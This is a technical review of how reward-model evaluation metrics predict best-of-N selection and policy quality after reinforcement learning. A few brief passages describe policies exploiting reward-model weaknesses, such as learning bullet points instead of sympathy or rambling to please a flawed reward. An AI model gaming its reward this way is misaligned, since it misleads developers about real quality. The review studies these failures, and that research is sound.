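The metrics guaranteed almost nothing about regret. The highest correlation among the 70 pairings of scorer and task was 0.473, and a correlation below 0.954 puts no limit on regret. Pairwise accuracy didn't limit regret in any pairing either, and only one MMRV did, lowering the maximum possible regret from 1 to 0.992.

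To test how well each measure predicted regret, Viola ranked the scorers on each task by that measure and used Kendall's tau to compare the result with their ranking by actual regret. The table gives the median tau over the five tasks. The last column converts tau, ignoring ties, into the share of scorer pairs in which the scorer with the better value on the measure also had the lower regret.

| Measure | Kendall's tau | Pairs of scorers in the right order |
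|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.86 | 93% |
| Average correlation within each question | 0.82 | 91% |
| MMRV | 0.66 | 83% |
| Correlation over all questions together | 0.64 | 82% |

Pairwise accuracy thus made the best predictions despite having one of the weakest guarantees. The guarantee is weak because a reward model with high pairwise accuracy could still make all its mistakes among the top-ranked responses, but the reward models in this test evidently did not differ much in where their mistakes fell.

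MMRV probably did worse because these answers are either right or wrong. Every misranked pair then differs by 1 in correctness, so MMRV reduces to the share of responses that are in at least one misranked pair. If one wrong answer gets the highest score, every correct answer counts as a violation, even if the rest of the ranking is perfect. MMRV did better on a similar test of automatic translation metrics, where people had graded the translations. Its median tau there was 0.52, compared with 0.56 for pairwise accuracy and 0.32 for correlation.

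The studies by Viola and by Gui and colleagues use the same responses and reward models, so they don't independently confirm each other. Those models date from about 2024, and some current ones may fail differently. More importantly for the dispute over top weighting, right-or-wrong labels can't show whether a reward model distinguishes an excellent response from a merely good one. Neither study tested NDCG.

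### Scores within and across prompts

The two kinds of correlation in Viola's test differ because some questions are easier for the policy than others. A reward model that gives high scores on easy questions and low scores on hard ones will correlate with true reward over the whole dataset, even if it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. These scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole dataset, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response with the highest GPT-5 score found the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

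Ties caused part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties almost disappeared, and it achieved 61% of the possible improvement on the same pairs, up from 21%. The gain did not carry over to a stricter best-of-4 test with limited computation. Pairwise accuracy can also be misleading if it excludes ties. GPT-5 was right on 67.6% of the pairs it scored differently, but on only 55.2% of all pairs if each tie counts as half right.

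Easy comparisons also inflate correlation and accuracy. Adding a deliberately bad response to each set raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the accuracy on separated pairs from 67.6% to 88.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the original four. A benchmark should therefore use responses that are as similar to each other as those best-of-N will compare.

In a smaller comparison of five language models as judges, ranking them by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by best-of-4 improvement, while ranking them by correlation within prompts reversed one pair. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that the overall correlation may identify the better judge even when it exaggerates how well a judge selects.

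Differences in score level between prompts matter when a developer selects across prompts, for example by keeping the best 30% of a large set of responses as training data. Adding 10 points to every score for one prompt leaves best-of-N and pairwise accuracy unchanged, but it could put all of that prompt's responses into the training set. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested the importance of these levels by subtracting from each prompt's scores the average score of separate responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the selected responses became less helpful for all six reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Selecting by the original scores gave average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, while random selection would have given 2.83.

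Training can improve selection across prompts even when it slightly lowers pairwise accuracy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on human ratings, one of which also learned each prompt's average rating. That version had a pairwise accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 76.1% for the other, but the responses it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points higher on average.

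## Which metrics predict policy quality after reinforcement learning

Pairwise accuracy predicted best-of-N results well, but it is much less reliable for reinforcement learning, and no other metric has clearly done better. Progress has been slow partly because reinforcement learning needs a separate training run for each reward model, whereas a developer can test 100 reward models in best-of-N by rescoring the same responses. The main studies have therefore compared only 7 to 17 reward models, too few to rank metrics that perform similarly.

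### Accuracy and its limits in 2024

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same pool of preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the true reward while the other nine acted as flawed copies, which gave 90 combinations. The team then optimized a policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against each reward model, once with best-of-1,280 and once with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They used no KL penalty, and measured success as

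(gain in true reward from the flawed model) / (gain in true reward from the true reward itself)

A value of 1 means the flawed reward model did as well as the true one. Across reward models, this measure's Spearman correlation (which compares rankings) with RewardBench accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained on equally accurate reward models could still have quite different true rewards.

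Even the figure of 0.61 is uncertain. In a follow-up with the same reward models, the researchers varied the KL penalty. The correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. Repeating the zero-penalty setting changed the correlation by 0.13, so a difference of 0.02 between two metrics means little.

Other results from that year were less encouraging. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that, in methods such as DPO, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs of answers had little or no relationship to the trained policy's win rate. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that more accurate reward models can produce worse language models. Low variance in the reward model's scores is one possible explanation.

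Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the final policies in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the paper that introduced the PPE data. Nine public reward models each scored 16 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scored response became the preferred one and a response from a random rank became the rejected one. The team trained one policy per reward model on these pairs with DPO, then entered the policies in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The policies' scores were based on 12,190 votes.

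Pairwise accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human votes predicted these scores better than any other metric. Frick and colleagues reported an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the arena scores. It rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Metrics that compared the reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots with people's ranking had almost no correlation with the arena scores, probably because averaging over many responses hides individual mistakes. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the arena scores.

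These correlations are uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. With that sample, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The team also compared seven metrics in seven categories of human votes, and about two of those 49 correlations would exceed 0.67 in absolute value by chance alone. A single reward model can also change a correlation considerably. In the data from the published tables, average accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones has a correlation of about 0.60 with the arena scores, but this drops to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, the best of the nine.

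The policies' arena scores were also close together, ranging from 1172 to 1216 with a margin of error of about 10 points on each, so the best policy would beat the worst only 56% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained model's 1178.

### NDCG and other top-weighted metrics

At least one study has tested NDCG on responses as a predictor of policy quality, and it did no better than pairwise accuracy. Wen and colleagues calculated several metrics on five responses to each prompt and compared them with the results of optimization. The table gives Spearman correlations.

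| Metric | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Reciprocal of the top-scored response's true rank | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| Share of possible gain in best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

NDCG, reciprocal rank and best-of-5 gain all emphasize the top of the list, and none clearly beat pairwise accuracy. Without ties, Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy must rank reward models identically. Ties were rare, so the gap of 0.015 between the two under PPO probably comes from sampling different test responses. NDCG trailed accuracy by 0.013, which could also be noise.

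The version of NDCG in this test was only moderately top-weighted. Its gains came from the responses' ranks, evenly spaced, so swapping the best two of five responses costs about 8 times as much as swapping the worst two, not 67 times as with exponential gains. (The printed formula would divide by zero for the top response, so the code presumably uses the standard discount.)

A more serious limitation is the choice of reward models. NDCG can predict policy quality better than accuracy does only if some reward models make a larger share of their mistakes near the top of the ranking than others do. These ten differed only in how many labels the researchers flipped at random, which probably spread their mistakes over the ranking in much the same way. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reward models whose mistakes are concentrated in different parts of the ranking.

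The test with bins of responses partly supports the critics of pairwise training. Accuracy best predicted PPO results on pairs of a high-ranked and a middling response, and best-of-N results on pairs of a middling and a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on the best responses because it optimizes more aggressively, but this is doubtful because best-of-1,280 nearly always picks from the top 1% of the reward model's own ranking. The most predictive pairs for PPO tested whether a reward model could tell good responses from mediocre ones, which is easier than ordering the very best.

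Frick and colleagues tested other measures that focus on the top-ranked responses. For each reward model they plotted the accuracy of best-of-K for K from 1 to 32, then recorded the highest point, the end point and the average squared shortfall from perfect selection. These measures correlated less with the arena scores than pairwise accuracy did. They suggest that such measures may matter less for DPO, which doesn't train on the policy's new responses. But the preferred response in every training pair was the winner of a best-of-16, so one would expect these measures to be relevant.

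*Personalized RewardBench* also uses NDCG, but to compare rankings of reward models. A high value means that a benchmark puts the better reward models first. The paper does not test whether a reward model that ranks responses with a high NDCG will train a better policy.

### RewardBench 2 and the effect of lineage

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative results on reinforcement learning. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. In the first five, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The sixth also tests the spacing of scores. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between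 right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

Benchmark scores predicted best-of-N performance well. The team generated 16 responses per prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained by imitation but not yet on preferences, and used each of 113 reward models to choose among them. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average results on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Many of the reward models came from the team's own training runs and shared data and base models, so they were less varied than 113 independently trained models would be. The team also chose a fairly weak model to generate the responses, because stronger ones answered too consistently to reveal differences between reward models.

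They then used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, and measured the resulting policies' average scores on nine tests. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, a version trained on the Tulu preference data with DPO, scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
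| Built on Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference after PPO.

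Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy quality after PPO is 0.72, calculated from the published scores. Without the three reward models that the team deliberately spoiled, it is −0.72. For best-of-16, the same 14 reward models still give a positive correlation of 0.66. So the benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but among decent ones, higher scores tended to go with worse policies after PPO.

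Malik and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to lineage, meaning whether the policy and the reward model started from the same trained model. By this definition, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have different lineages, even though both come from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. They also tried a weaker KL penalty with the mismatched reward models, but the gap remained. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own starting model, instead of using the published reward model directly.

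They don't establish why lineage matters. Reward models in their tests slightly favoured responses from the model they were built on, but it is unclear how that would produce such a large difference. The mismatched reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among Tulu's responses in best-of-16, so they could evidently judge the policy's initial responses. Their weakness must have another cause, perhaps how they spaced their scores or how they judged the new responses that appeared during training.

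The evidence for a lineage effect rests on three mismatched reward models and one policy. A convincing test would also require training a Llama Instruct policy to see whether the Tulu-based reward models then do worse. The same pattern appeared when the researchers scored the 17 reward models on three other benchmarks (the original RewardBench, PPE and RM-Bench), so the problem is not specific to their own questions.

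The reported PPO scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, over several training settings. This is a reasonable way to compare what reward models can achieve, but it leaves out any later decline, so it doesn't test whether a metric predicts overoptimization.

### Discounting harmless mistakes

If some scoring mistakes don't hurt a policy, a metric that ignores them should predict training results better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* turns this idea into harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts a prompt as correct if the preferred response gets the highest score. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

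highest score among the worse responses < max(score of the preferred response, policy's average score)

Suppose the policy's average score is 0, and the reward model gives −0.5 to the better of two responses and −0.2 to the worse. Ordinary accuracy counts this ranking as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the worse response still scores below average and the policy probably won't learn it. If the worse response had scored 0.3, both metrics would count the ranking as a mistake.

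The new metric can give a reward model full credit for a score that teaches the policy to avoid its best response. This happens in the example if the better response, which scores −0.5, is the best the policy can write. A reward model could even reach 100% by scoring every test response below the policy's average. This could happen if the test responses come from other models and the reward model penalizes their style.

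The researchers used RLOO to train four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters each, on 13 public reward models. They ran each combination three times, for 156 runs in all, and used ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher Spearman correlation with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did. Picking the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the largest possible gain than picking the one with the highest ordinary accuracy.

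Still, no correlation exceeded 0.4 in the main experiment, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so neither metric was a reliable guide for any single policy. The advantage of harm-aware accuracy is more credible than the individual correlations because similar results appeared with another dataset, another true reward and a GPT model as judge.

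The team also tried giving less weight to responses the policy was unlikely to write, but this didn't help consistently, perhaps because such responses can become common later in training.

Accuracy predicted policy quality less well here than in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, perhaps because these 13 reward models came from different developers, while theirs differed only in label noise. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect in a side experiment on best-of-N, where accuracy was less predictive for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data.

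### Checking the judge's reasons

Generative judges write out their reasons, so researchers can measure the quality of those reasons as well as the judges' choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge can choose the right response for a bad reason. In its example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic response to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic one uses bullet points. A policy trained with this judge might learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

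The fidelity score is the share of pairs on which the judge both picks the right response and gives the right reason. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair, using people's comments where a dataset included them, and then decided whether the judge's explanation matched it. On a sample of 53 judgments, its decisions agreed closely with people's.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with PPO, using seven judges in turn. The policy earned 1 point when the judge preferred its response to a fixed reference response, and lost 1 point otherwise. The table gives the correlation between each metric, measured on three sets of test pairs, and the policy's average score on eight benchmarks.

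| Metric | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity score | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Much of this contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B. It was about as accurate as Qwen3-14B on all three sets, but it gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct choices on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed partway through training, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. Without RRM-32B, the correlations recalculated from the published scores are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 for label accuracy and 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score still predicts better, but by a much smaller margin.

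Lai and colleagues had trained two of the six remaining judges to give the right reasons, and each of the two produced the best policy among judges of its size. This is good evidence for the training method but weaker evidence for the fidelity score as a general metric, which would need a test on judges that other teams had trained for other purposes. The fidelity score also requires written reasons, so it can't evaluate an ordinary scalar reward model.

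Still, RRM-32B illustrates a problem that no ranking metric can solve on a fixed set of pairs. If bullet points and sympathy go together in the test data, a judge that relies on either one will order the responses correctly and score high on both pairwise accuracy and NDCG. The difference between the judges shows only when the policy starts to write responses that have one feature without the other.

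### Whose responses to test on

Evidence is mixed on whether a reward model should be tested on responses from the policy it will train. Wen and colleagues compared test sets whose responses came from four models, including the policy, and from the original RewardBench.

| Source of test responses | Correlation, best-of-N | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.644 | 0.648 |
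| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses gave the highest correlation for PPO but the lowest for best-of-N. The best-of-N result is odd because that method chooses only among the policy's own responses. The figures from the four models varied by about 0.03 to 0.05 between samples of test responses, so the advantage for PPO may be due to chance.

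The choice of test prompts also seems to affect how well accuracy predicts policy quality. As the researchers replaced more of the test prompts with rewritten versions, accuracy predicted PPO results less well. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* similarly found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the policy's training set. A developer who knows which prompts the policy will train on should therefore use some of them to test the reward model.

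A benchmark with fixed responses and a metric that ignores the policy gives the same ranking of reward models for every policy. If one policy learns best from reward model A and another from reward model B, as Razin and colleagues found with small policies, that ranking must be wrong for at least one of them. Harm-aware accuracy avoids this problem because it depends on the policy's average score.

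Testing a reward model on the policy's initial responses is also not enough. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among Tulu's initial responses but some of the worst at training it. A better test would sample responses at several points during a training run and measure the reward model on each batch. This takes more resources than a benchmark, but a developer could stop the run early and reuse the responses to test other reward models.

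### Small samples and substitute rewards

The studies differ in almost every respect, so their correlations are not directly comparable.

| Study | Reward models | Policy | Training | Source of true reward | Correlation with policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PPO | Another of the ten reward models | Accuracy 0.67, NDCG 0.66 on the same lists |
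| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 for the benchmark overall |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | Nine benchmarks | Benchmark score 0.72, or −0.72 without spoiled models |
| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | 13 | Four models, 1–3 billion parameters | RLOO | ArmoRM | Below 0.4, some negative |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Qwen3-8B | PPO | Eight benchmarks | Label accuracy 0.22–0.38, fidelity score 0.92–0.96 |

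Part of the variation comes from which reward models the researchers included. Adding a few terrible ones raises the correlation between almost any sensible metric and policy quality, because they score badly on every such metric and produce terrible policies. Restricting the comparison to leading reward models lowers the correlation. A developer choosing among good reward models should care most about this restricted comparison, where accuracy has predicted policy quality worst.

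Using a reward model as the true reward makes experiments inexpensive and its scores exact, but it can hide mistakes that the true reward shares with the models being tested. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the true reward and its flawed copies had the same architecture and came from the same data. If all ten overrated long answers, a policy that learned to ramble would appear to improve. ArmoRM is more independent of the reward models it was used to evaluate, though public reward models often share some training data.

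Benchmarks and human votes avoid this problem but measure different things. Mathematics and coding benchmarks may miss improvements in tone or usefulness, which are often the reason for using a reward model. Human voters respond to style as well as substance. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the arena scores for style, their correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, but their correlations with accuracy on checked answers did not change.

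### A study that would decide the matter

A decisive comparison would need many more reward models. Suppose the correlation with policy quality is 0.6 for accuracy and 0.7 for NDCG, and the two metrics have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 90 reward models. Existing studies could have missed an advantage of this size for either metric.

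The reward models would also have to fail in different ways. Researchers could vary the training data, loss, size and base model, and include some that confuse excellent responses with good ones and others that overrate a few bad responses. All of them should be good enough that a developer might use them, because otherwise the study would mainly confirm that terrible reward models don't work.

In the tests, the policy would write perhaps 32 responses to each prompt, and people or a reliable checker would grade them. The researchers could then calculate pairwise accuracy, harm-aware accuracy, best-of-N regret, score variance and NDCG from the same lists. They should fix the gains and discounts for NDCG in advance, because trying many versions on the same reward models would favour whichever fitted the noise best. Repeating the measurements on responses from partway through training would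 show how quickly each metric goes out of date.

The researchers would then use each reward model to train at least three policies, including some from a different lineage, with one algorithm that preserves the size of score gaps and another that normalizes them. With 90 reward models, three policies, two algorithms and two runs of each combination, they would need 1,080 training runs. That many runs would be practical only with small policies, so they would need to repeat some of them with larger ones. They should record true reward at several KL distances, not only at the best checkpoint, and have people judge a sample of the final responses.

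Finally, the researchers should choose the best metric on half of the reward models and test it on the other half. Besides correlations, they should report how much policy quality a developer would lose by picking the reward model that each metric ranks first. They should also compare every metric with a short trial run, in which they briefly train a policy on each candidate and have people grade a few hundred responses. If no metric predicts final policy quality better than a trial run of similar cost, developers could do the trial run instead.
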